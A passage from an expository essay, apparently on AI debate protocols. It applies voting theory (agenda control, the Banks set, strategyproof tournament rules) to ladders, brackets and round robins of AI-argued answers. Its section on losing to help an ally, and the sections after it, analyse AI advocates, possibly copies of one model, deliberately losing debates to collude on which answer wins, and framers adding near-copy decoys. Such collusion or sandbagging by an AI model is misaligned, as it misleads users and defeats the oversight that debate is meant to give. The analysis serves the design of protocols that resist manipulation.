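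- **First debate.** A vote for A leads to A and a vote for B leads to B. Judges 1 and 3 prefer A.

A is now the final answer. The difference comes from judge 3, who likes C best but votes for A in the second debate because C would lose to D, judge 3's last choice.

In 1984, Shepsle and Weingast published a shortcut for finding the winner. We start at the end of the ladder, keep the last answer, and work towards the front, keeping each answer only if it beats every answer kept so far. The last one kept is the winner. On the ladder B, A, C, D, we keep D, drop C because it loses to D, keep A because it beats D, and drop B because it loses to A, so A wins.

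For these four answers, the winner depends only on which answer enters last:

| Enters last | Winner when judges look ahead |
|---|---|
| A | C |
| B | A |
| C | B |
| D | A |

Entering last is usually an advantage when judges decide each debate on its merits. When judges look ahead, the last answer can win only if it is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other answer head to head. Otherwise the panel can make sure that it faces an answer that beats it in the final debate. Looking ahead changes the winner on ten of the twelve ladders. Miller notes that whenever looking ahead changes the winner of a ladder, the new winner beats the old one head to head.

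### The Banks set

*Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) identifies exactly which answers a framer can make win on a ladder when the judges look ahead. It also uses chains, but these are stricter than the earlier ones: each answer must beat every answer below it, not just the next one, so the chain contains no cycle. An answer belongs to the Banks set if it is at the top of such a chain and no answer outside the chain beats all its members.

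In the example, A belongs to the Banks set because it is at the top of the chain A, B, D, and the only other answer, C, loses to B. B belongs through the chain B, D, C, since A loses to C. C belongs through the chain C, A, since B and D both lose to A. D beats only C, and B beats both D and C, so D does not belong.

Banks proved that a framer can make an answer win exactly when it is in this set. The framer puts the chain at the end of the ladder, with the favourite first and the bottom of the chain last, and puts all the other answers before it. To make B win, the framer uses the ladder A, B, D, C. Barberà and Gerber show that the favourite can also win from the front of the ladder, which is the worst place for it when judges decide each debate on its merits.

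The framer therefore loses D but can still choose among A, B and C. Banks also proved that the set has at least three members whenever there is no Condorcet winner, so the framer then keeps some power even when judges look ahead. On a ladder, however, judges who look ahead never choose an answer that all of them rank below another answer on the list, which rules out the worst result from the earlier example.

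Foresight protects judges less when they vote to accept or reject each answer in turn. Suppose the order is D, C, A, B. If the judges rejected both D and C, they would choose A over B. A majority prefers C to A, so if the judges rejected D, they would accept C. The first vote is therefore effectively between D and C, and judges 1 and 2 prefer D. The panel accepts D immediately, although every judge prefers B to D. Miller shows that a framer can make any member of the top cycle win this way. Foresight does remove one weakness of the parliamentary rule, since a Condorcet winner now wins wherever it is on the list.

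In a bracket, the order of the two first-round debates can change the winner. Suppose A meets B and C meets D. If a panel that looks ahead judges A against B first, the final answer is B. If it judges C against D first, the final answer is A. The pairings are the same, but the panel knows different things when it decides each debate. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, argue more generally that theorists had underestimated the framer's power over voters who look ahead because they had studied only ladders.

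### Judges who only want the truth

Even experienced politicians do not always vote this way. In the 1950s, the US House of Representatives considered a bill to give federal money to schools. Representative Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to states with segregated schools. In Miller's simplified account, the three groups had these rankings:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
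| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Northern Democrats could have gotten the original bill, their second choice, by voting against an amendment they supported, but Miller points out that such a vote could have angered their voters. Some people suspect that the Republicans did plan ahead and backed the amendment only to kill the bill.

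A lone user who wants the truth is even less likely to look ahead. A user who can already rank the answers doesn't need to, because the top answer wins in any order. If the user's verdicts would form a cycle, looking ahead could change the result, but only if the user could predict their own verdicts on debates they had not yet heard. Someone who needs debates to decide usually can't do that.

Foresight also makes individual verdicts misleading. Judge 3 names A the winner over C while believing that C is better. An AI model trained on that verdict would learn the wrong lesson about which argument was more convincing. But fresh copies of an AI judge that see only the current transcript cannot look ahead.

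Remembering earlier winners is more practical. *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight* (Miller, Grofman and Feld, 1990) describes a committee that adopts a new proposal only if a majority prefers it to the current choice and to every earlier choice. If the proposals come in the order B, A, C, D, the committee starts with B and replaces it with A. It rejects C, which beats A but loses to B. It also rejects D, which loses to A, so A is the final answer.

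Miller and colleagues proved that this procedure gives the same result as foresight on the reversed ladder, so its possible winners are also exactly the Banks set. The judges can decide every debate honestly without predicting anything. The procedure does require some extra debates, such as the one between C and B here. The framer can still choose among three winners, but now has to think about which answer goes first instead of which goes last.

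### Agendas that the participants build

So far, one framer has set the whole agenda. *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) studies what happens when anyone on the panel can add to it. Members keep proposing options until nobody expects to gain from what would follow another proposal. On a ladder, the panel then votes on the options in reverse order, with the first proposal entering last.

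If there is a Condorcet winner, it always wins. This protects against a framer who leaves it off the list, because some participant would gain by proposing it. If there is no Condorcet winner and the participants also vote with foresight, the possible results are exactly the Banks set. Replacing the framer with an open process therefore doesn't reduce the number of answers that can win, but it spreads the power to choose among them.

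Much of that power goes to whoever speaks first. In the four-answer example, each judge can get the result they want by opening with an answer that their first choice beats. Judge 1 can get A by proposing B or D, because A wins whenever either enters last. Judge 2 can get B by proposing C, and judge 3 can get C by proposing A.

The results are less reassuring if participants plan the agenda carefully but then decide each debate on its merits. In a six-option example from Dutta and colleagues, such a panel can choose an option even though every member prefers the same alternative. Opening the agenda also helps only if somebody on the panel knows the missing answer. A user who asks an AI what caused a power cut may have no explanation to add.

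The advocates might know of one, but they may have reasons to influence the list. Dutta and colleagues note that when candidates can decide whether to run in an election, every non-dictatorial voting rule sometimes gives a losing candidate a reason to withdraw, because withdrawing changes the winner. An advocate can similarly change the winner by staying in the tournament and deliberately losing at the right moment.

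### Losing to help an ally

In a single debate, one advocate's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to hold back. In a tournament, an advocate whose own answer is bound to lose may still care which other answer wins. Advocates are often copies of one AI model, as in the experiments by Carro et al. and Rahman et al., and copies could share a preference about which answer wins. Those experiments did not test whether advocates would cooperate on that basis.

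*Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament* (Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz) distinguishes two ways to gain from losing. A competitor may lose on purpose to improve its own chances, which cannot work on a ladder or in a bracket because a single loss means elimination. Or two competitors may fix the debate between them so that one of them wins the tournament.

The second kind of manipulation works in the four-answer example. D normally beats C, but the advocate for D could leave out its best argument and let C win.

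| First round | Winner if everyone tries to win | Winner if D loses to C on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, D against C | A | C |
| A against C, B against D | B | B |
| A against D, B against C | A | A |

When D meets C in the first round, D normally beats C and then loses to A in the final. If D's advocate loses to C on purpose, C beats A in the final. When one of the three brackets is drawn at random, this raises the chance that C or D wins from 0 to 1/3. D's advocate gives up nothing, because D could not win in any bracket. A framer with an ally arguing for D can therefore make C win, which no choice of bracket alone could do.

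### Why a third is the limit

Altman and his co-authors proved that under any tournament rule that always elects a Condorcet winner and leaves nothing to chance, a pair can sometimes gain by fixing a debate. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, credit Altman and Kleinberg with extending the result in 2010 to rules that involve chance.

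Some rules prevent pairs of advocates from gaining when one loses to the other on purpose, but they sometimes reject a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other. One rule by Altman and Kleinberg guarantees a Condorcet winner among n answers only a 2/n chance of winning. With eight answers, a true answer that beat every rival might win only one time in four, which is a serious drawback in a tournament meant to find the truth.

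Schneider and colleagues instead asked how little a pair can gain if a Condorcet winner must always win. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each answer belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' chances of containing the winner add up to 2, and at least one pair has a chance of 2/3 or less. If that pair reverses the verdict between its members, one of them becomes a Condorcet winner and is certain to win, so the pair gains at least 1/3. The same argument works for longer lists if every other answer loses to all three.

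A random bracket achieves this limit, because no pair can gain more than 1/3. Fixing a debate helps only in brackets where the two allies meet and the usual winner of their debate would lose later. The proof shows that for every such bracket, there are two others in which the pair gains nothing.

The four-answer example shows why at most one bracket in three can help the pair. D loses to C on purpose because A would beat D in the final. If A and C swap places, D meets A in the first round and is out before it can help C. If A and D swap places, D and C can meet only in the final, where one of them wins whatever they do. These are the other two brackets in the table. The proof for longer brackets swaps whole blocks of answers, and makes some further swaps to avoid counting any bracket twice.

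A random ladder is more vulnerable than a random bracket to advocates who lose on purpose. Schneider and colleagues consider a strong answer that beats every rival except a weak one, which loses to all the others. With eight answers, one of these two wins a random ladder 61% of the time. If the weak answer loses to the strong one on purpose, the strong one becomes a Condorcet winner, which beats every rival and so always wins, and the pair's chance rises by 39 percentage points. In a random bracket, the strong answer can lose only if it meets the weak one in the first round, so the same trick adds only 14 points.

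Counting wins in a round robin can be even worse. Suppose seven answers stand in a circle and each beats the next three. They all have three wins, so whatever the tie-breaking rule, at least one pair of neighbours has a combined chance of winning of no more than 2/7. If the neighbour that would have beaten the other loses on purpose, the other has four wins and is certain to win the tournament.

### How the limit can mislead

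A limit of 1/3 still allowed C and D to go from no chance to a real one. Another measure is how many times larger a pair's chance becomes. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026) credits Pennock and co-authors with introducing this measure and with observing that a random bracket places no limit on it. The best possible limit for any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is a factor of 3/2, and the paper proves that Randomized Death Match achieves it. In this method, the organiser repeatedly picks two surviving answers at random, has them debate, and removes the loser.

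In the four-answer example, this method gives C and D a combined 2/9 chance of winning if everyone tries to win. If D always loses to C on purpose, their chance rises to 1/3, exactly 3/2 times as much. But even when everyone tries to win, the method gives weak answers a better chance than a bracket does. D wins one time in 18, whereas it never wins a bracket.

The limit of 1/3 also assumes that the allies know how every other debate would end. Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, studied uncertain outcomes. If neither side's chance in any honest debate differs from 1/2 by more than ε, the most a pair can gain in a random bracket is

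ε/3 + 2ε²/3

If the stronger side wins at most 80% of the time, ε is 0.3 and the limit is 16 percentage points. Repeating each debate nine times and taking the majority verdict, as the previous section considered, can raise that 80% to 98%, which raises the limit to 31 points. More reliable verdicts protect the true answer from random mistakes, but they also make it easier for allies to predict when losing on purpose will help.

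Hiding information from the advocates can help discourage deliberate losses. Schneider and colleagues suggest announcing a bracket as late as possible, because the gain from fixing a debate can be up to three times as large once the draw is known. In the example, the gain for C and D rises from 1/3 to 1 if they learn that they meet in the first round. A system could start a new copy of each AI advocate for every debate and tell that copy only about its current opponent. The copy might still guess which answers remain and which of them its opponent could beat.

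Larger groups can gain more. If three advocates cooperate, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can keep their gain below 2/5 in every case. Schvartzman and colleagues (2019) proved in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* that the limit must be above 1/2 for large enough groups, and they designed a rule that keeps the gain to at most 2/3 for groups of any size.

None of these limits helps if all the advocates are trying to make the same answer win. The limits apply to the chance that some member of a group wins, which is always 1 when the group includes everyone. In the four-answer example, only the advocate for C has to lose on purpose to make A win. To make D win, the advocates for A and B both have to lose on purpose. In either case, the favourite becomes a Condorcet winner and wins every ladder and bracket, so the order of debates no longer matters and the judge sees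 no sign of a cycle. Preventing this depends on the advocates' goals. An advocate whose only goal is to win its own debate, as in the original proposal by Irving and his co-authors, has no reason to lose on purpose.

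## A committee steered by its agenda, and whether that was fair

Charles Plott, whose path independence condition came up earlier, and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to decide which aircraft to own. They explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that preliminary meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. The club was to choose a fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

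They designed an agenda to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. A later questionnaire showed that a different fleet would have beaten every rival in a head-to-head vote.

### How a Condorcet winner could lose

That other fleet would have won on a ladder or in a bracket if members had always voted for the fleet they preferred. But the club's agenda divided the fleets into groups instead of pairing single fleets, and each vote removed a whole group.

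Suppose five committee members choose among a fleet of small planes, a fleet of large planes and a mixed fleet.

| Members | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Small | Mixed | Large |
| Two | Large | Mixed | Small |
| One | Mixed | Small | Large |

The mixed fleet beats each of the others by three votes to two. But if the committee first votes on whether all the planes should be the same size, four of the five members may well vote yes, because that keeps their first choice available. A yes vote eliminates the mixed fleet, and small planes then beat large ones by three votes to two.

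The two members who like large planes best could prevent this. If they realise that a yes will lead to small planes, their last choice, they can vote no, and the mixed fleet wins with their support. But they have to know what the other members want.

Grouping answers in AI debates can eliminate a Condorcet winner even with a single, consistent judge. Suppose the judge in the power-cut case thinks there is a 40% chance that a storm was the cause, a 35% chance that a faulty switch was and a 25% chance that a cyberattack was. The storm would win a debate against either rival. If the first debate is about whether the weather was to blame, the judge decides that it was not, because the other two causes add up to 60%. The storm drops out and the faulty switch wins. If the first debate is about whether somebody caused the power cut on purpose, the judge rejects the cyberattack, and the storm then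 beats the switch.

These verdicts don't depend on a cycle, a change of mind or a misjudged argument. The guarantee for Condorcet winners holds only when each debate is between two single answers, so a designer who wants to keep it should not let groups of answers debate each other.

### Agenda control in the laboratory

The club's vote happened only once and could have gone Plott and Levine's way by luck, so they tested their method in a laboratory. Participants filled 21 roles, each with its own payments for five options, so the researchers knew what each role would favour. They then wrote four agendas, each meant to produce a particular outcome, and three did. The fourth failed after the participants held a straw vote, which revealed their preferences to one another.

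Plott and Levine concluded that the club's decision was not due to chance. If all five options had been equally likely to win each time, three or more of the four agendas would have worked by luck less than 3% of the time. But four trials can't show how widely the method works, and Plott and Levine acknowledged that they did not yet know its limits or the exact principles behind it.

The participants in these trials had little opportunity to talk, and some theories predicted that an agenda would matter less to a group that communicated more. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) tested this in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, using a new set-up that encouraged discussion, the "chocolate pizza design". The agenda was still a predominant factor in what the group chose. The result doesn't transfer directly to AI debate, because the participants were talking to each other rather than listening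 to opposing advocates, but it is evidence against the idea that more talk is enough to make the order harmless.

Experience may do more than information to make voters look ahead. In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments* (Eckel and Holt, 1989), participants at first decided each vote on its merits and looked ahead more often as they gained experience. Meeting repeatedly with the same preferences encouraged this more than publishing how many voters held each set of preferences, so information alone may not explain the upset after the straw vote. *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* also reports laboratory results that contradict the claim that voters always look ahead. People who consult AI debates usually settle a question once and move on, so they get little of the practice that helped these voters.

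Planning an agenda does not seem to take much expertise. *Agendas and Strategic Voting* (Holt and Anderson, 1999) describes a classroom exercise in which students vote on which projects to fund. Different agendas produce a voting cycle and too much spending. In the discussion afterwards, students work out for themselves how to manipulate the result.

People may also tolerate a framer who does this openly. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* studied committees in which a chair set the order of votes on a series of separate yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals, and chairs used the order to their own advantage. The other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. This reaction doesn't show whether the chairs had treated the members fairly.

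### The case against steering

Plott and Levine could get their fleet without lying to anyone or miscounting a vote. A critic who still thinks that this kind of steering is wrong might argue as follows about a user who has read a series of AI debates:

1. A change in the user's belief is fair only if arguments decide it.
2. The order of the debates is not an argument for any answer.
3. In some series of debates, the order decides which answer the user ends up believing.
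4. In those series, the user's belief did not change fairly.

When D won the ladder B, A, C, D in the four-answer example, arguments decided every verdict, and the order decided only which pairs the judges compared. If a belief is fair only when arguments alone affected it, hardly anyone has any fair beliefs, because people come across books, teachers and news in an order that nobody planned.

The critic has a better case against a framer who chooses the order to make the user believe a particular answer. Such a framer relies on the user not knowing how the missing debates would have gone. In the example, D can win only if the judges never hear it debated against A or B.

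### Was there a group preference to subvert?

In a 1977 law review article, Levine and Plott considered the charge that they had steered the committee unfairly. They replied that a group may have no preference apart from the procedure it uses to choose. If every order gives a different result, and no result better reflects what the group really wants, there is no group preference for an agenda to subvert.

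The reply does not fit their own case very well, because answers to the questionnaire showed that one fleet would have beaten every other. Many people would call that fleet the club's preference.

It fits cycles better, but even there it excuses too much. The four-answer example has no Condorcet winner, yet all three judges prefer B to D, so a framer who makes D win goes against a preference they all share.

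The drawing of electoral districts raises a similar problem. Patty and Penn (2014), in *Social Choice and Legitimacy*, discuss *Vieth v. Jubelirer*, a 2004 US Supreme Court case in which Pennsylvania Democrats complained that the state had drawn its districts to put their party at a disadvantage. All nine justices agreed that severe partisan map-drawing is incompatible with democratic principles, but they could not agree on a test for it. Justices and litigants proposed six standards across this case and an earlier one, and the leading opinion in 2004 held that courts had no usable standard. Just as the justices could condemn the worst maps without being able to say which map was fair, someone can object to a rigged order of debates without knowing of a perfectly neutral one.

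Levine and Plott's reply is weakest when the question is about a fact. Whether the storm caused the power cut doesn't depend on how the debates are scheduled, so a framer who leads the user to the wrong cause has misled them, even if the user had no settled opinion beforehand.

A user can also expect more from a series of debates than a committee can, because a user is one person. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) point out that an individual can at least hope that her reasons, considered in full, support her decision. When a group combines its members' views, it may be logically impossible to make the group's reasons and its decision agree. But one person's reasons may also fail to support her decision, as happened with the judge who compared flood schemes by counting criteria.

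### Riker's doubts and Mackie's defence

The political scientist William Riker took the problem much further in his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*, where he argued against the belief that voting reveals the will of the people. He called this belief populism. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, explains that Riker's argument has two parts. First, different voting methods can pick different winners from the same preferences, and we have no independent way to check which winner is correct. Second, people can manipulate any method, through the agenda or by voting strategically, so we can't tell whether a result is the one honest voting would have produced. Riker called the results "arbitrary". Dowding notes that he meant they cannot reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they were random.

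*Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) reports that Riker concluded populism was empty rather than immoral. He thought phrases such as "the will of the majority" often refer to nothing. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, a critical essay, quotes his boldest claim, that unmanipulated outcomes are "meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones".

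Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) replies to Riker at length, defending democracy against doubts about cycles, agenda control and strategic voting. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, Mackie (2009) argues more briefly that cycles are absent or trivial among large numbers of voters, and that nobody has demonstrated harmful ones in real legislatures. Mackie concludes that agenda control is of limited importance, and that giving everyone equal access to the agenda could deal with what remains. A manipulator, Mackie adds, might escape notice in any one vote but not in all of them.

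Dowding restates this last objection with an everyday case, saying that if he isn't sure what his wife has just said, it doesn't follow that he can never be sure. He agrees that Riker sometimes reasons this way, but thinks Riker's main claim does not depend on it. *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* argues that even if cycles are rare, their rarity does not answer Riker.

Riker's boldest step goes too far when applied to a user of AI debates, because the mere possibility of manipulation does not make every result worthless. Suppose the final answer is correct 80% of the time when nobody has manipulated the order and never correct when somebody has. If framers manipulate one question in a hundred and the user can't tell which, the user should still be about 79% confident in an answer. If framers manipulate half of all questions, the user's confidence should fall to 40%. The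 main difficulty is that the user probably won't know how often framers manipulate the order, and that a framer is most likely to interfere with the questions on which they have something to gain.

Mackie's claim that cycles are rare gives such a user only limited comfort, because it concerns large electorates and panels of judges are small. Feld, Grofman and Miller found that when options vary continuously in several respects, as budgets do, an agenda can move a majority towards the centre of opinion much more easily than away from it. This makes McKelvey's result, that an agenda can lead a majority almost anywhere, less alarming. But the possible causes of a power cut have no centre, so nothing similar protects a user who wants to know which one is true.

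Equal access to the agenda is more useful. A user who can see the full list, add to it and ask for a different order has a good chance of noticing the framer's influence. In the four-answer example, D wins only one of the twelve ladders, so any other ladder will produce a different winner if the verdicts stay the same. A wins five of the twelve, so if the framer had steered towards A instead, another ladder picked at random would produce a different winner 64% of the time.

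Nicholas Miller even defended cycles, arguing in 1983 that they help keep a democracy stable because the losers of one vote can hope to win a later one on the same issue. Mackie discusses this argument and objects that outcomes any minority could overturn would be arbitrary and would create more discontent than they relieved. Even if Miller is right about politics, his argument doesn't apply to questions of fact, because nobody gains when a false answer wins a later vote.

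Riker himself thought elections worthwhile because they let voters remove bad officials. He thought voters only had to judge well enough that bad officials were more likely than good ones to lose their jobs. Users could likewise abandon a debate service that keeps misleading them. This works for questions whose answers users later learn, such as whether a repair stops the power cuts. On other questions, users may never find out that the service misled them.

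### Patty and Penn on giving reasons

Patty and Penn think that Riker and many of his critics misread the mathematics. They say that Riker expected too much of the result of a vote, and that his critics were wrong to dismiss the theorems as irrelevant. They accept that a group with conflicting goals may have no best choice, but they argue that its choice can still be legitimate, provided it has a justification.

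The justification relies on an accepted way of comparing the options, which the chapter *Principles and Legitimate Choice* calls a principle. According to *The Possible Dream*, Nou's review of the book, each step of the decision must be consistent with the principle, and later steps must follow from earlier ones. The justification must also explain why it leaves out some of the options.

These conditions rule out the worst answer in the four-answer example. Suppose the principle consists of the panel's verdicts on all six pairs: A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C. On a strict reading, a justification is a list in which each answer beats all those before it, and every answer not on the list loses to at least one that is. For example, the list D, B, A justifies choosing A.

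Such lists are the chains that define the Banks set, read from the bottom up. The conditions therefore allow A, B and C, but not D. A, B and C are the three answers that a framer could make win on a ladder if the judges looked ahead.

A framer could therefore still choose among A, B and C and give reasons for any of them. That may be enough for a town that must build one of four flood schemes. It is less helpful to a user who wants to know which answer is true, because such reasons can support three incompatible answers equally well. The result also depends on accepting the panel's verdicts as the standard, and *Social Choice and Legitimacy* gives no guidance on which principle people should adopt.

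In the chapter *A Social Choice Theory of Legitimacy*, Patty and Penn write that knowing a choice could be justified is arguably not enough, because an observer might reasonably demand to know how the decision-makers actually reached it. By that standard, a framer who hides the order fails even when the final answer is justifiable.

Nou finds the same idea in American administrative law. Under the *Chenery* principle, a government agency has to rely on the reasons it gave when it acted and cannot substitute better ones later. A similar requirement would suit debates, since an order can look neutral after the fact. A framer who already knows the verdicts could try sorting the answers alphabetically, by length, by date or by other rules until one made their favourite win. If ten neutral-sounding rules each gave an effectively random order, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of them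 made D win the four-answer ladder. Committing to a rule before anyone has seen the answers prevents this.

### What the user should believe

Clubs and parliaments usually have to choose something, but a user who has read a series of debates can suspend judgment or believe the winning answer only to some degree. How strongly they should believe it depends partly on how much they know about the order of the pairings.

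Suppose first that nobody steers the debates, and a system puts eight answers on a ladder in random order. Exactly one answer is true. As in the earlier examples, the true answer wins each of its debates 80% of the time, and two false answers are evenly matched. The final answer is then true 42% of the time. However, a winner that started first on the ladder and won all seven debates has a 91% chance of being true, while one that entered last and won only one debate has a 24% chance.

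The critic was right that the order is not an argument for any answer, but it does show how many debates the winner won, which is evidence. Hiding an arbitrary order harms users even when nobody is trying to deceive them, because they can't allow for its effect and have only the average of 42% to rely on.

If a framer chose the order on purpose, the user needs to know more than the order. Suppose the four-answer example concerns a question of fact, the user initially considers all four answers equally likely, and the verdicts are as reliable as in the last example. The user updates each answer's probability by multiplying it by 0.8 for every debate the answer won, 0.2 for every debate it lost and 0.5 for every debate it was not in, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

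| Answer | Probability after the ladder B, A, C, D | Probability after all six debates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% |
| B | 12% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 10% |
| D | 49% | 10% |

The user reasoned correctly from genuine arguments in both cases. The framer raised the user's confidence in D from 10% to 49% by showing only three of the six debates. This supports the critic's conclusion, although the fault lies in how the evidence was selected, not in the influence of order itself.

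Publishing the order would not fix this, because the figures after the ladder already assume the user can see who debated whom. The framer would also have to reveal that they knew the verdicts in advance and wanted D to win. The user would then realise that D's victory shows only that some ladder lets D win, which is true of every answer in the top cycle. Here, the top cycle includes all four answers.

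A framer can also choose an order for a good reason, such as putting the answer that experts favour last to protect it from a judge's random mistakes. The user would still want to know this, because the answer's victory then reflects the experts' opinion as well as the debate. If the experts were wrong, the order would protect a false answer.

Suspending judgment is sometimes right. If three answers start out equally likely and the debate verdicts form a cycle, each answer has one win and one loss, so each still has a probability of one third. The user has no reason to prefer one, and believing whichever one won a ladder of debates would be a mistake.

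With four answers, the user can do a little better. After all six debates, A and B are each four times as likely as either C or D, but neither is more likely to be true than false. The user should suspend judgment between A and B while doubting C and D. If the user has to act before learning more, picking A or B is reasonable, but they should prefer an action they can reverse if the answer turns out to be false.

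## Rules that hold every debate

The framer in the last example misled the user by showing three debates out of six. A round robin pairs every answer with every other answer, so the framer can't choose the pairings or hide any debates. If the verdict on each pair is fixed and each debate has a judge who knows nothing about the other debates, the order of the debates doesn't affect the results.

Holding a debate between every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 debates, while a ladder or bracket takes n − 1. Eight answers need 28 debates instead of seven, and sixty-four need 2,016 instead of 63.

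The extra debates do not always improve accuracy. Suppose again that the true answer wins each debate 80% of the time, that false answers are evenly matched, and that the answer with the most wins is the final answer, with ties broken at random. With four answers, the true one wins the round robin 64% of the time, the same as in a bracket with half as many debates. With eight answers, it wins the round robin 65% of the time and a bracket 51% of the time. But a bracket that holds each debate three times and takes the majority verdict reaches 72% with 21 debates, fewer than the round robin's 28, if the repeats are independent.

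The round robin does better than a bracket when the judge makes the same mistake every time it hears a given pair. Repeating a debate then doesn't help, and a framer who has privately found the mistakes can cut the true answer's chance of winning a bracket to 21%. In the round robin that chance stays at 65%, because the framer has no pairings to arrange.

### Choosing a winner from the full results

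A round robin exposes a cycle but does not resolve it. In the four-answer example, A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C. B beats D by three votes to none, and every other verdict is two to one. Turning these six verdicts into a final answer still requires a rule.

Copeland's rule picks the answer with the most wins, so here A and B tie with two each. The philosopher Ramon Llull described the rule in 1299, and the mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed it independently in 1951. It makes sense for questions of fact if all verdicts are equally reliable. In the earlier calculation of what a user should believe, the answers with the most wins were also the most probable.

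The uncovered set leaves out any answer that some rival "covers". One answer covers another if it beats that answer and also beats everything that answer beats. B covers D because B beats D and also beats C, the only answer D beats. Nothing covers A, B or C, so those three form the set. The theory of brackets calls these answers "kings". C is a king even though it beats only A, because A beats both B and D.

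The uncovered set often contains several answers. That may be enough for a user with an open question, but someone who has to act needs a single answer. Horan and Sprumont (2022), in *Two-stage majoritarian choice*, object that a rule with several winners at best postpones the decision and at worst leaves it to an improvised tie-break.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, also uses the size of each majority. The panel goes through the verdicts from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The accepted verdicts then rank the answers. The panel accepts B over D first, so D cannot win. The other five verdicts have equal margins, so the result depends on the order in which the panel takes them. If it takes A over B and then B over C, it rejects C over A, and A wins. If it starts with C over A and B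 over C, it rejects A over B, and B wins. C wins if C over A and A over B come first.

The five equal verdicts can come in 120 orders. A wins in 60 of them, B in 38 and C in 22, so a framer who sets the order can choose among three answers, much as on a ladder. Such ties are unavoidable with three judges because every margin is 3–0 or 2–1. A single judge provides no margins unless they state their confidence or hear each debate several times.

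Maximal lotteries, first proposed by Germain Kreweras in 1965, choose the winner at random, with the odds set so that the answer drawn is at least as likely to beat any given rival as to lose to it. In the example, A, B and C each get a chance of one third. Against A, C wins, B loses and A ties. Against D, two of the three win. Some versions use margins of victory and others only wins, but both give the same odds here.

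The table shows each answer's chance of winning if a lot settles whatever the rule leaves open.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Uncovered set | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Ranked pairs | 50% | 32% | 18% | 0% |
| Maximal lotteries | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Random ladder, for comparison | 42% | 25% | 25% | 8% |

If every judge prefers B to D, then any judge who prefers D to some third answer also prefers B to that answer. B therefore always covers D, which is why D is excluded. All four rules choose from the uncovered set in this example, and they always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one.

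The draw has to be random, and the framer must not be able to repeat it in private. Otherwise, the framer could redraw until their favourite answer wins, and so could choose any answer that has a chance of winning.

### Adding answers and near-copies

The framer can still change the list in a round robin. Without C, A wins under all four rules. Adding C as a decoy cuts A's chance of winning to a half under Copeland's rule or ranked pairs, and to a third under the other two. On a ladder, the same decoy let the framer make D win. In a round robin, the framer can weaken A, but still needs luck or control of the tie-break to make a particular answer win instead.

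The framer may not need a new idea for the decoy, because an AI model can easily write the same answer several times in slightly different words. Voting theorists call answers clones if no judge ranks any other answer between them. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing clones, while keeping at least one, doesn't change the chances of winning for any answer outside the group.

Copeland's rule fails this test badly, because the framer can make A, B or C win by adding weaker copies of answers, without changing the order of the debates. If the framer adds a slightly weaker copy of A, A beats the copy and wins outright, with three wins to B's two. If the framer adds a weaker copy of C instead, B beats the copy and wins outright. Making C win takes more copies. With two weaker copies of A and two of C, the list has eight answers, and C wins five debates while A and B win four each.

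Adding copies of an answer helps it less when the winner comes from the uncovered set. A weaker copy of A never enters the set, because A covers it. But if A and two copies beat each other in a cycle, all three enter, and a random draw from the set picks a version of A with probability 3/5 instead of 1/3.

Ranked pairs is independent of clones when all the margins differ. When some margins are equal, its independence depends on how it breaks ties. Maximal lotteries do better, since A and its copies together have a one-third chance of winning, however many copies there are.

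All of this assumes that every copy gets the same verdicts against outsiders. Real judges make mistakes, and each copy gives them another chance to make one. If a true answer has an 80% chance of beating one false rival and the errors are independent, it has only a 33% chance of beating all of five near-copies. Merging near-copies before the debates would help, but whoever decides which answers are "the same" would then gain some of the framer's power.

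### A fixed order with a shortlist first

Horan and Sprumont want a rule that always picks one answer and is as consistent as possible when the list changes. They show that ladders do poorly on consistency, using an example with the same pattern of verdicts as the four answers here. On the ladder D, C, A, B, A wins. If the framer deletes D, B wins on the ladder C, A, B, even though A beats B and every judge thinks D is worse than B.

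Their two-stage majority rule also uses a fixed order, but differently. An answer goes on a shortlist if no answer earlier in the order beats it. The winner is the last answer on the shortlist. It beats all the others on the list, because any earlier answer that beat it would have kept it off.

For the order B, A, C, D, the shortlist starts with B. A joins because it beats B. C and D both lose to B and stay off, so A wins. The ladder in the same order ended with D. This run needs three debates if the organiser drops each answer as soon as it loses to an earlier one. In the worst case, the rule needs all six.

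Horan and Sprumont prove two guarantees that limit what a framer can do by editing the list while the order stays fixed:

- If an answer wins on each of two lists, it also wins on the combined list.
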